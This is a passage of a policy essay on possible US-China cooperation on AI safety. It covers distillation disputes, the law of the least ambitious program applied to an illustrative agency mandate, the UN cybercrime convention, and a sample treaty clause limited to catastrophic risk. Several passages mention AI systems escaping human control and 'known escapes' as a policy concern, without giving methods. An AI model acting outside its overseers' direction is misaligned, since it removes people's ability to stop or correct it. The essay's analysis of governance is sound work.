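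Critics also point to Anthropic's commercial interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Chinese open models threaten the company's business. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that when people believe AI will decide national security, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary firm, which raises its value. American critics agree with some of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

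Beijing also has reason to doubt American safety arguments because American businesspeople have used the Chinese threat to argue for opposite policies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed safety regulation because he thought the greatest risk of AI was that China would win. Amodei cites the same risk in an essay where he argues for regulation. Both arguments lead to policies that leave China with fewer chips or more competition.

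### What Americans suspect

Many Americans think Beijing would use safety talks to gain time. Chinese companies could catch up while American ones slowed down, and Washington might not find out until the gap had closed. This is why Amodei's third step mentions "the challenges of verifying compliance."

A related suspicion is that a promise from Beijing would not bind its laboratories. There is some evidence for this, since TC260's guidance on catastrophic risk is voluntary and China's leading companies publish little about how they apply it. But the Chinese government has more power over its companies than the White House has over American ones, so the doubt is about whether it would use that power. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, asks why a state that routinely censors video games has not tried to slow AI research. Its leaders may not believe the worst warnings, or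 they may believe them but fear falling behind more. Either explanation could also apply to the Trump administration.

The angriest dispute is about distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) describes the practice as fairly common in the industry, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of "illicitly" extracting abilities from its closed models. Anthropic does not sell to these companies. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that since September 2025 it had barred customers in China and majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere.

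A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and defended distillation as a technique many AI companies use, which suggests that the main disagreement is over what counts as theft. Outsiders can hardly settle the dispute, because the best evidence is in the American companies' usage records.

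Amodei explained why copying matters so much to him in a letter of 27 July, reported in *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026). Copying a model by distillation takes far less computing than training one from scratch, so China can build better models than its supply of chips would normally allow, which partly defeats the chip controls.

This accusation weakens the fear that China would race ahead during an American slowdown. If Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distilling American models, they will have less to copy when American progress slows. The American lead would still shrink, but more slowly than if Chinese companies relied wholly on their own research. How long American companies could safely wait depends partly on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, and nobody has published a good estimate of that.

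### Which safety knowledge could help a rival

The suspicion that China would use safety talks to acquire technology is the easiest to examine in detail. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, goes through the main techniques:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It can teach a model to respect freedom and equality, or to follow Communist Party ideology.
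- *Evaluations of dangerous capabilities* measure, for instance, how well a model can attack computer systems. A developer could use the same tasks to train the model to attack better.
- *Interpretability research* studies what happens inside a model. A few discoveries have led to more efficient designs, which are most useful to developers short of chips, as many in China are.

Safety technology can also encourage risk-taking. During the Cold War, the United States shared permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. It did not share them with Pakistan, partly because officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it could control them better. A Chinese army that trusted its AI more might likewise use it in more dangerous places.

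RAND concedes that China's researchers would probably discover most of this knowledge themselves, but it thinks even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up. It recommends talking about risk management, red lines, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. It thinks Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of the Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of it.

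Bessent's plan to exchange "best practices" for testing models comes close to RAND's second category. General advice, such as testing a model with its safeguards removed, would not help anyone build a weapon, but the test questions might. A joint agency would have to keep those questions secret from its own members, including the United States and China, which know the most about the subject.

The history of the locks also supports starting talks early. According to RAND, earlier contact between American and Soviet specialists helped make sharing possible, while the lack of such contact hindered it with China and Pakistan. Refusing to talk about safety until the two sides trust each other would therefore make trust less likely.

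### Sincerity, truth and advantage

In much of the September quarrel, participants mix up three questions: whether someone believes a claim, whether it is true, and who gains if governments act on it. Karpf separates them. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

The Global Times report concludes from Anthropic's commercial interest that the warnings are "groundless". But the Hugging Face break-in happened regardless of that interest, and TC260 included a very similar case in its framework two days after the essay. Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is a forecast, and his commercial interest doesn't make it better or worse.

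Amodei's claim about a Chinese lead is weaker, though he may believe it just as firmly. Bauschard agrees that the United States should not simply stop while China continues, but he asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country with a better model would still need factories, minerals and trained engineers to build drones. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, since Amodei fears AI that escapes human control but assumes that a Chinese AI would remain a weapon under human control. The two dangers could apply at different times or to different systems, but Amodei would need to explain this. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead might cause a conflict if Beijing decided to act before the lead became permanent.

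Chen's claims should be judged the same way. As the minister responsible for catching spies, he probably believes that foreign agencies will use AI to hack China, and the flaws that defenders found using Anthropic's Mythos Preview are evidence that AI can help with hacking. But if Beijing acted on his warning, his ministry would gain power and Chinese suppliers would gain customers. His claim that AI-written rumours threaten "ideological security" may be sincere and even accurate, but acting on it would protect the Party's hold on power.

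A true warning can still do harm if people hear it as hostile. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. He suggests talking about what both countries stand to lose. The study concerned the public, and negotiators may be less easily offended.

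### Costs that count as evidence

Speeches are poor evidence of sincerity because they are easy to make. A policy with real drawbacks at home is better evidence, but only if the government would have been unlikely to adopt it without believing in the danger. The table applies this test to three actions by each government.

| Government | Action | Who bears the cost | Would a government that only wanted an advantage do it? |
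|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Restricts chip sales to China | American chip makers, in lost sales | Yes |
| United States | Barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Anthropic, which turned both off for everyone | Probably, to keep strong models from rivals |
| United States | Signed a safety accord with six companies | Nobody is bound to pay anything | Yes |
| China | Kept companies waiting for months to launch chatbots in 2023 | Chinese developers, in lost time | Probably not, but it was mainly worried about content |
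| China | Is considering limits on foreign access to its best models | Chinese developers, in lost users | Yes, to keep its technology at home |
| China | Is drafting a mandatory standard for agents | Chinese developers, if regulators can hold back a product | Probably not, if the standard has that power |

By this test, Beijing has shown that it is serious about controlling content, and Washington has shown that it is serious about staying ahead. Neither has yet shown that it is serious about preventing catastrophe, and both have retreated. Trump revoked Biden's order, and TC260 dropped its sentence on weapons and self-replication. China's agent standard could change its record, and a law making the White House accord binding would change the American one.

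Each government could also give evidence that its safety arguments are sincere by accepting a rule that hurts its own strongest companies. For Beijing, that would be a limit on publishing the weights of dangerous models. For Washington, it would be a limit on what American laboratories may do with closed models, including those they use only internally. A government that proposes only the rule that hurts the other side gives no evidence of whether its arguments are sincere.

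Of the signals proposed, a pause would require the greatest sacrifice. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants American developers to halt AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China kept racing, they would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks a slowdown by one country cannot be enough, because making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei rejected a pause in his second essay, at the end of November, as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland's plan would test Beijing's sincerity as well as prove Washington's, but the American president would have to support it.

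An easier course is to rely less on sincerity. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. If an inspector could confirm that a laboratory had kept to a limit, neither government would need to know whether the other's leader fears runaway AI.

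## How far unanimous agreement would shrink a joint mandate

An inspector can check whether a laboratory has kept to a limit only after governments have agreed on one. Nobody can force the United States or China into a treaty, so each could reject any part of an agency's mandate that it disliked. If both did this freely, the agency might have very little to do.

### The least willing party sets the limit

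Underdal (1980), in *The politics of international fisheries management*, studied how countries jointly manage fish in the Northeast Atlantic. He argued that when every important party has to agree, and nobody links the proposal to other issues, joint action can go no further than "the least enthusiastic party" will accept. He called this the law of the least ambitious program.

With a single subject, the law means that the lowest limit caps the agreement. Suppose three governments are negotiating how many AI models inspectors may examine each year. Each accepts any number up to its own limit, and the limits are 20, 12 and 3. The highest number that all three accept is 3. In general, if government *i* accepts any level of ambition up to *Lᵢ*, the most ambitious possible agreement is min(*L₁*, …, *Lₙ*). If the first government raised its limit from 20 to 100, the maximum would still be 3.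 The result can also be lower than 3, because the most reluctant government may hold out for 1 or the talks may collapse.

In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz identify the assumptions behind the law: a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, states weigh the expected consequences of each option, and they care only about their own gains and losses. The last assumption is doubtful for the United States and China, since many people in Washington judge AI policy by whether it preserves the American lead. A government that cares about its rival's gains may refuse a rule that benefits both countries if the rival benefits more, so it will accept less than the law implies.

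Underdal later added that only "pivotal" parties, those the agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. Even a superpower is not always pivotal. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect although the United States had repudiated it. In AI, whether a government is pivotal depends on the task. British and American testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 without needing Beijing's permission because the model was available to them. But nobody can delay the publication of a Chinese model, or learn what a Chinese laboratory uses internally, without the Chinese government's help. The same applies to Washington and the closed American models.

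### Six subjects and two governments

A mandate would cover several subjects, and the two governments are reluctant about different ones. The example below scores each government on six subjects by the highest level of cooperation it would probably accept:

- 0: the agency has no role.
- 1: the governments exchange views and practices.
- 2: they report incidents to each other in an agreed form.
- 3: each tests models at home to a common standard and shares the results.
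- 4: the agency's own staff inspect.
- 5: the agency can hold back a system.

These illustrative scores are rough judgments based on each government's rules, statements and refusals, and a reasonable person could change most of them by a point.

| Subject | United States | China | Lower score | Reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 0 | 3 | 0 | Washington rejects policing of speech abroad; Beijing wants rules against false information made with AI |
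| Biological misuse | 3 | 2 | 2 | CAISI already tests models for it; China has guidance but no binding test |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 2 | 2 | Both want warnings, and each suspects the other of planning attacks |
| Loss of control | 2 | 3 | 2 | Washington proposed an incident channel; Xi asks for shared rules |
| Open weights | 3 | 1 | 1 | Tests before publication would fall mainly on Chinese companies |
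| Military use | 1 | 1 | 1 | The leaders have exchanged general assurances |
| **Total** | **11** | **12** | **8** | |

If the governments settle each subject separately, each subject gets the lower of their two scores, for a total of 8 out of a possible 30. They are about equally ambitious overall, but because they want different things, each loses between a quarter and a third of what it would accept. Inspectors do not visit laboratories, and no subject gets beyond incident reports.

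If Xi became willing to let an agency halt dangerous systems, China's score on loss of control would rise from 3 to 5, but the total would stay at 8 because Washington would still accept only 2. On cyberattack and military use, both governments would have to move to raise the total. An advocate with limited time should therefore talk to American officials about loss of control and to Chinese officials about open weights, which is roughly the reverse of what each government most wants to discuss.

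The example also shows that a narrower mandate allows stronger powers, because it leaves out subjects that one or both governments strongly resist. Suppose the founders gave the agency the same powers over everything called "AI safety", as a short treaty might. The outcome would be the lowest of all twelve scores, 0. Leaving out political content would raise it to 1, and keeping only biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control would raise it to 2.

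Additional members can only lower these figures or leave them unchanged. A third government that refused any role for the agency in open weights would reduce the total to 7. In *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, Victor (2006) concluded that overcoming Underdal's law in climate policy requires limiting the key agreements to fewer countries, chosen for their importance. An AI agency could begin with the United States and China, or with the few countries that have advanced laboratories, although this would disappoint the developing countries that Beijing says it wants to include.

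Adding up the scores can make very different agencies look equal. Hovi and Sprinz say that a program can be more ambitious by covering more issues or by regulating more strictly, and that it may be unclear which of two programs is more ambitious when one is broader and the other stricter. A total of 8 could come entirely from talks, or from testing in one subject and some reporting.

### Trading one subject for another

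The law applies only when governments judge each proposal on its own merits, which diplomats seldom do. Washington could accept something it dislikes on one subject in return for something it wants on another. Suppose American officials want common tests of open-weight models before publication, which would raise that subject from 1 to 3, and Chinese officials want the agency to receive reports of AI-made "disinformation", which would raise political content from 0 to 2. The next table assigns invented values to both changes.

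| Change | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights from 1 to 3 | +4 | −3 |
| Political content from 0 to 2 | −3 | +4 |
| Both together | +1 | +1 |

Each change would fail on its own because it would leave one government worse off. Together, the changes leave both governments better off and raise the total from 8 to 12. But the agency would then receive reports about political speech, which would have been outside its mandate if the governments had settled each item separately.

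A smaller trade avoids this. China could accept common tests for biological misuse if the United States accepted common tests for loss of control. Each subject would rise from 2 to 3 and the total from 8 to 10, without adding content to the mandate. China's concession on biology would also be easier to get than one on open weights, since TC260 already recommends keeping weapons knowledge out of training data. For a larger Chinese concession, Washington could offer something else, such as early access to closed models for foreign defenders. Whether content enters the mandate depends on what the negotiators are prepared to trade, so an American government that wanted to keep it out would have to decide what it would trade before the talks began.

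### Exceptions to the law

Hovi and Sprinz give several reasons to expect more than the law implies, the most obvious being that many organisations decide by majority. But governments evidently use majority voting less often than they agree to it. In a database of environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, majority voting of all kinds made up about 28 percent of the decision rules written into the texts and 10 percent of those used in practice, while unanimity or consensus made up 47 percent of the written rules and 79 percent of those used. A majority rule also would not help to found an AI agency, because other states cannot vote the United States or China into membership.

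Unanimity also lets any party block the removal of a measure once it is in force. In 1990 each permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq, but once the sanctions were in force, a single permanent member could keep them in place. An agency that required unanimity to change its work could protect its biological tests from a later American president who disliked them. The same rule would protect a role in political content, so a bad trade would be hard to undo. The protection is weaker if a member can leave, as Trump has been quick to do with other international bodies.

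The order of votes can matter too. Suppose Washington prefers a modest program and Beijing a stronger one, and both prefer either program to none. If they vote on the stronger program first, Washington can veto it, knowing that Beijing will then accept the modest one. If they vote on the modest program first, Beijing can veto it and expect Washington to accept the stronger one. The two governments would argue about the order, and either might walk out. Still, a less ambitious government that prefers a strong agreement to none does not always get its way.

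Payments can also bring a reluctant government to agree. In the 1980s Britain was the member of the European Community least willing to limit pollution from large power plants. Other members compensated Britain's allies until it stood alone, and it gave way. Isolating a government this way requires more than two parties, so in talks between only the United States and China, one would have to pay the other directly.

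Another way around the law is to give members different obligations, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for states with and without nuclear weapons, so that the more willing government does more. This helps only if that government is also the main source of the danger. In the example, China accepts more on loss of control, but most of the known escapes involved American systems. The United States accepts more on open weights, but Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Biology is the exception, because American laboratories have the most capable models and CAISI already tests them. Stricter duties for the United States there would cover much of the risk for a while, though Congress might ask why American companies should face duties that Chinese ones do not.

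### Easy promises and good compliance

Even if the agency's members kept all their promises, that would not prove the agency was working. Some scholars had found that states mostly obey their treaties without much enforcement, and had blamed violations on unclear wording or weak administration. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that governments choose which treaties to make, and mostly choose ones that ask for little. In their invented example, a school board member attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and in a rival district, which has not. The two orchestras make equally few mistakes, but hers may be playing easier pieces.

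They measure a treaty by its "depth of cooperation", or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, some famous agreements were shallow. The first American-Soviet deal on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Most of the cuts under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, came before states had ratified it.

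Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of keeping the rules. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100 percent. Threatening to restore high tariffs for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the same pattern is plausible for AI. A government that had promised to hold back its best models would gain more by cheating than one that had promised to exchange test methods.

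The late Cold War treaties fit the model poorly, because they made deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can tell how much the treaties changed. World trade supports the model better. Under the old trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments agreed to larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they reversed this, and a ruling now stands unless all members reject it.

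Each score for an AI agency should be judged by what it would add to current behaviour. A score of 1 on military use would add almost nothing, since the two governments already make general statements about it. Even a score of 2 on cyberattack and loss of control would change something if the agency made the governments' incident channel work. They announced the channel in September but have published no rules for it. An agency whose founders promised only to exchange "best practices" could report full compliance every year without constraining either country.

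### The UN cybercrime convention

The closest real test of these ideas is the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, whose negotiators disagreed about security much as Washington and Beijing disagree about AI. Russia and China count some kinds of speech as threats, while Western governments mainly want to protect computers, data and the people criminals attack through them.

Russia started the UN cybercrime treaty process with a General Assembly resolution in 2019. The resolution passed by a margin of 19 votes, with Western governments generally opposed, according to LeidenAsiaCentre's *Towards a UN Centric Cybercime Treaty* (2024). Those governments saw no need for a new treaty and wanted more countries to join the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, which had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention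 on Cybercrime* (2026).

During nearly five years of talks on the UN cybercrime convention among more than 150 countries, Russia proposed offences of extremism and incitement to subversive activity, and China proposed one of spreading false information. The text that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 includes none of them. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) divides the adopted offences into attacks on computer systems, such as hacking and malware, and older crimes that technology makes easier, such as fraud, the sexual grooming of children and the spread of intimate images without consent. The adopted content offences protect individuals and do not cover criticism of governments.

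When Qatar ratified the UN cybercrime convention, it refused to be bound by the three articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, saying that they conflicted with Islamic law and its own legislation and values (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*).

Underdal's law describes this list of offences fairly well, even though the negotiating committee could have adopted text by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Perhaps the Western states could have won a vote on the speech offences, or perhaps Russia and China expected that a treaty that included those offences would attract too few of the countries that hold the evidence.

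The law does much less to explain the convention's provisions on cooperation. Members must help one another obtain electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills*, an article from the American free speech group FIRE, points out that many countries punish speech that severely. So a government that failed to make "extremism" an international offence can still make it a serious crime at home, ask other members for the suspect's data, and ask them to keep the request secret.

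One of FIRE's examples concerns AI. Malaysia's Cybercrimes Bill 2026 would set a prison term of up to seven years for fake content made or altered by computer with intent to break another law. Malaysia has signed the convention, and if it ratified, it could ask another member for evidence about the maker of a satirical deepfake of a minister.

FIRE campaigns against such laws, and its warning is a forecast because nobody has yet used the convention. Courts or other bodies must supervise the investigative powers, and a government may refuse a request if it has good grounds to believe the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions. The Budapest Convention also covers electronic evidence of any crime, so the wide reach did not originate with Russia. The clause survived, while the speech offences did not, because Western police also wanted foreign evidence. That shared interest makes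 the clause more instructive for AI than the speech offences. Both camps could accept "serious crime" because each would define it by its own laws, just as Beijing and Washington could each define "AI safety" by their own fears.

The signatures also suggest that American support for an agreed text may not last from one administration to the next. Biden's officials let the General Assembly adopt the convention without a vote. When it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, China, Russia, Britain and the European Union signed, but the Trump administration did not. A State Department spokesperson quoted in The Record, a cybersecurity news site, said that the United States "continues to review the treaty". By December 2026 the convention had 96 signatories, including Canada and Australia, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026).

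Signing commits a state to little, however, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. All three rejected the clause that would let another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. The first governments to accept the treaty's duties have thus ruled out enforcement by that court, much as Downs and colleagues would expect.

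The omitted speech offences are already back under discussion. The General Assembly told the negotiating committee to draft a protocol, a supplementary treaty, on "additional criminal offences as appropriate", according to UNODC, the UN crime office that serves as its secretariat. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe what governments have asked for:

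- China wants to criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI. It would also make advertising, technical and payment firms liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services.
- Russia's draft includes extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content. It adds a general clause on other intentional unlawful acts online that cause substantial harm, and more powers of electronic surveillance.
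- Brazil has raised online violence against women and children.

In talks on a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, the European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint and want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds an offence. The United States calls the talks premature because the convention is not yet in force, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. Brazil supports the talks but also warned against offences that lack international consensus.

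Talks on the protocol must wait until the committee agrees on rules of procedure, and it will not meet formally again until January 2027, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. China's proposal is the best available evidence for its score of 3 on political content in the example above. It also suggests that a government that doesn't get the content it wants when an agency is founded will ask again, so a veto at the founding would protect Washington only if later additions also needed its consent.

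The comparison is limited because the cybercrime convention can work without the United States, though less well, since American companies hold much of the data that foreign police want. A joint AI agency without either country would miss most of the laboratories it was meant to monitor. Washington and Beijing would therefore both have more leverage in AI talks than they had on cybercrime.

### When a small mandate is enough

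How much a mandate must contain depends on how the danger works. An agreement to report incidents can be useful at a score of 2. After an accidental break-in, both governments want it known that nobody ordered an attack, so neither has much reason to cheat. Downs and colleagues accept that such coordination needs little enforcement. A score of 2 would be nearly useless against biological misuse, because a report would probably come too late. The lowest useful score there is probably 3, because tests have to find the danger before the public gets the model. A country that tests its own models also protects people abroad, so testing has some value even if the other country does less.

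Open weights are the hardest case, because one publisher can undo everyone else's restraint. If American companies waited a year to publish models with a dangerous ability and a Chinese company did not, attackers would use the Chinese model. Testing models and sharing the results would warn defenders, but only the power to hold back a release would stop the spread, and neither government is close to accepting that power.

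These thresholds change the value of the two trades. The smaller one raises biological misuse to the level at which an agency could prevent harm, and keeps political content out. The larger one adds more points, but on open weights it yields only a warning, and in exchange Washington would have to let the agency take complaints about speech. Even without a trade, the agency would be worth founding for its incident reports, as long as nobody mistook it for protection against a pathogen.

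## Drafting a mandate limited to catastrophic risk

The diplomats who negotiate a mandate will have left by the time the agency's staff apply it. If the founders agree to exclude political speech, they have to write the exclusion clearly enough that a determined foreign ministry lawyer cannot reinterpret it ten years later. No government has published such a mandate, but existing treaties, two draft AI treaties and a European code offer models for most of it.

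| Part of the mandate | What it settles | Where a drafter could look |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of harms | Which dangers the agency may deal with | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| Threshold of damage | How large a danger must be | California's law on frontier models |
| Exclusion clause | What the agency may never treat as its business | The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on the World Health Organization |
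| Annex of technical triggers | When reports and tests begin | Chemical Weapons Convention; draft AI treaties |
| Amendment rule | Who may change each part | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Body for disputes | Who decides what the words mean | The 1996 opinion again |

### A fixed definition with lists that experts can update

The subject of the Chemical Weapons Convention hardly changes, but its technical lists do. In the copy published by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Article II counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit the claimed purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal in a waterworks but counts as a weapon in an artillery shell. A laboratory may keep a little nerve agent to test gas masks, but not a tonne, which is far more than testing requires.

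A separate annex lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine much of what states must declare and what inspectors visit. A chemical can count as a weapon under the Convention without being on these schedules. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent of the Novichok family, which the schedules did not list. The attack still broke the Convention, because the general definition of a chemical weapon covered any toxic chemical used to harm people. Members added the Novichok agents to the schedules in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

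An AI treaty could copy this structure, with a general clause that sets the outer limit and an annex that lists where inspectors should start. The test of purpose would be harder to copy. A model that finds software flaws helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them, and no quantity would be evidence of an intent to attack, as a tonne of nerve agent would. Loss of control involves no bad purpose. An AI treaty therefore has to rely on what a model can do and on what has already happened.

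### Which harms to list

The preamble to the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) lists only two sources of global security risks from AI, uncontrolled systems and "human misuse", and leaves out harm through content.

The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, is more exact. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the makers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. CSET lists four risks that those companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. All but manipulation match harms that both governments already name. The code defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That definition could be translated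 into Chinese without also covering ordinary accidents, such as a warehouse robot dropping a box.

But the European list is open-ended, and companies must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, which explains systemic risk in the AI Act, also covers democratic processes and "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Beijing could fit nearly all of its chatbot test into that phrase. A drafter should copy three of the four entries and leave out the surrounding definition.

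A mandate that covers only a few harms can still create a powerful agency, as a draft from MIRI shows. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, name a single danger, an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody can safely test whether a system meets that description, they presume that anyone who trains a model beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build one. To enforce the limits, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve medium-sized training runs in person, governments would gather nearly all AI chips into monitored buildings, and some research would become illegal. So the founders need to limit the agency's powers as well as its subjects. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement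 does not yet exist.

### What the World Health Organization could not ask

In May 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) voted to ask the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. UN specialised agencies may ask the Court only legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities. In July 1996 the judges found, by 11 votes to 3, that they could not answer because the question fell outside the scope of the WHO's activities, according to the Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996).

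The International Court of Justice's opinion *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) begins with the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution. The judges accepted that these allow the WHO to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and to prepare for them. Those effects are the same whether or not the attack was legal, so the WHO could do its job without knowing whether it was. WHO members had argued that no health service could cope with a nuclear explosion and that prevention was the only remedy. The judges replied that the WHO could take only the preventive measures that fell within its functions. Even the last function on the list, to take "all necessary action" towards its objective, did not cover the question of legality.

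This rests on the principle of speciality, which holds that an international organisation, unlike a state, may not act on any subject it chooses and has only the powers its founders gave it for a particular purpose. If the staff of an AI agency argued that they had to police deepfakes because one might start a deadly riot, their good aim would not give them the power to do so under the judges' reasoning. A vote would not give them that power either, since the judges held that following the correct procedure cannot make a decision valid if it lies outside the organisation's powers.

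The doctrine of implied powers loosens this limit. In 1949 the Court ruled that the United Nations could claim compensation for harm to its staff, although the Charter did not mention such claims. It reasoned that an organisation also has the unwritten powers "essential to the performance of its duties". How far these powers extend is disputed. In the WHO case some states would have allowed only implied powers that were absolutely necessary, according to *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, a law article on the proceedings. An AI agency responsible for preventing cyberattacks might plausibly claim that it had to read chatbot companies' user records, which would give it access to a great many political conversations.

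An organisation's practice can also widen its mandate, because judges can treat members' consistent practice as evidence of what they agree the text means. The WHO had studied nuclear war for years, but its reports covered the effects on health, and the 1993 vote had met opposition. A government that wants to keep an agency narrow should therefore object early and on the record when the agency goes beyond its mandate.

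The opinion offers less protection than it first appears to. The judges relied partly on the UN's division of labour, in which other bodies handle disarmament, and a separate AI agency would not be part of such a system. The case also reached them only because the WHO wanted their answer, whereas an AI agency could publish a report on disinformation without asking a court. The most useful passage for a drafter is the judges' quotation from an older ruling, which said that a commission for the river Danube could use its functions fully "in so far as the Statute does not impose restrictions upon it". A mandate that explicitly excludes a subject is therefore stronger than one that only leaves it off the list.

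### A sample clause

The following text applies these lessons. The figures are illustrative.

> 1. The Agency shall act only to prevent, detect and contain a catastrophe that results from:
> (a) a person or group not acting for a state using an AI system to make or use a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon;
> (b) a person or group not acting for a state using an AI system to break into or disable computer systems; or
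> (c) an AI system acting outside the direction of the people responsible for it, in a way that they cannot readily stop.
>
> 2. A catastrophe is an event, or a series of events with one cause, that kills at least 1,000 people, cuts off electricity, water or hospital care for at least one million people for a week, or causes at least 10 billion US dollars in damage.
>
> 3. The Agency may require reports and common tests when a trigger in the Annex occurs, whether or not a catastrophe follows. The Annex may contain only triggers that could lead to a catastrophe under paragraph 1.
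>
> 4. The Agency may not act because of what an AI system or its user has expressed about politics, religion, history or public affairs, or because of the system's effect on elections or public opinion. This protection for expression applies whether the expression is true or false and whether or not a member's law forbids it. Technical instructions for a harm in paragraph 1 are not such expression. Each member keeps its own laws on expression.
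>
> 5. The Agency has only the powers stated in this treaty and may not enlarge them through practice.

The draft mandate does not use the words "safety" or *anquan*. Paragraph 1 covers the harms on which official documents agree most, and leaves attacks by states to other talks. The founders would probably add an exemption for military systems.

The threshold in paragraph 2 is deliberately high. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A state regulator can reasonably worry about accidents of that size, but an international agency that did so would soon be dealing with ordinary crime. The main use of the threshold in paragraph 2 is to keep minor harms out of the annex, such as an AI-written email that defrauds a small business.

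The sample clause for paragraph 4 covers political expression whether or not a government has banned it. Most drafts would probably protect only "lawful expression", but that exclusion would fail where it was most needed. Chinese law forbids advocating Taiwan's independence, so the exclusion would not cover a chatbot that did so in China. The last sentence of the sample clause still lets Beijing censor chatbots at home, so Beijing loses only the right to ask the agency for help.

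Despite paragraph 5, a court might allow the agency minor powers that the text does not state, such as renting an office. It would have more trouble allowing the agency to read user records.

### The annex

The simplest trigger is computing power, which developers can estimate before they train a model. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval for those above 10²². Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do 10²² FLOP in roughly a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, would have been banned under MIRI's draft but is below the EU threshold.

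Both lines also go out of date, because developers learn to get more ability from the same computing power. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by ability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A sensible annex would use computing power to decide which models to look at and leave the judgment to tests:

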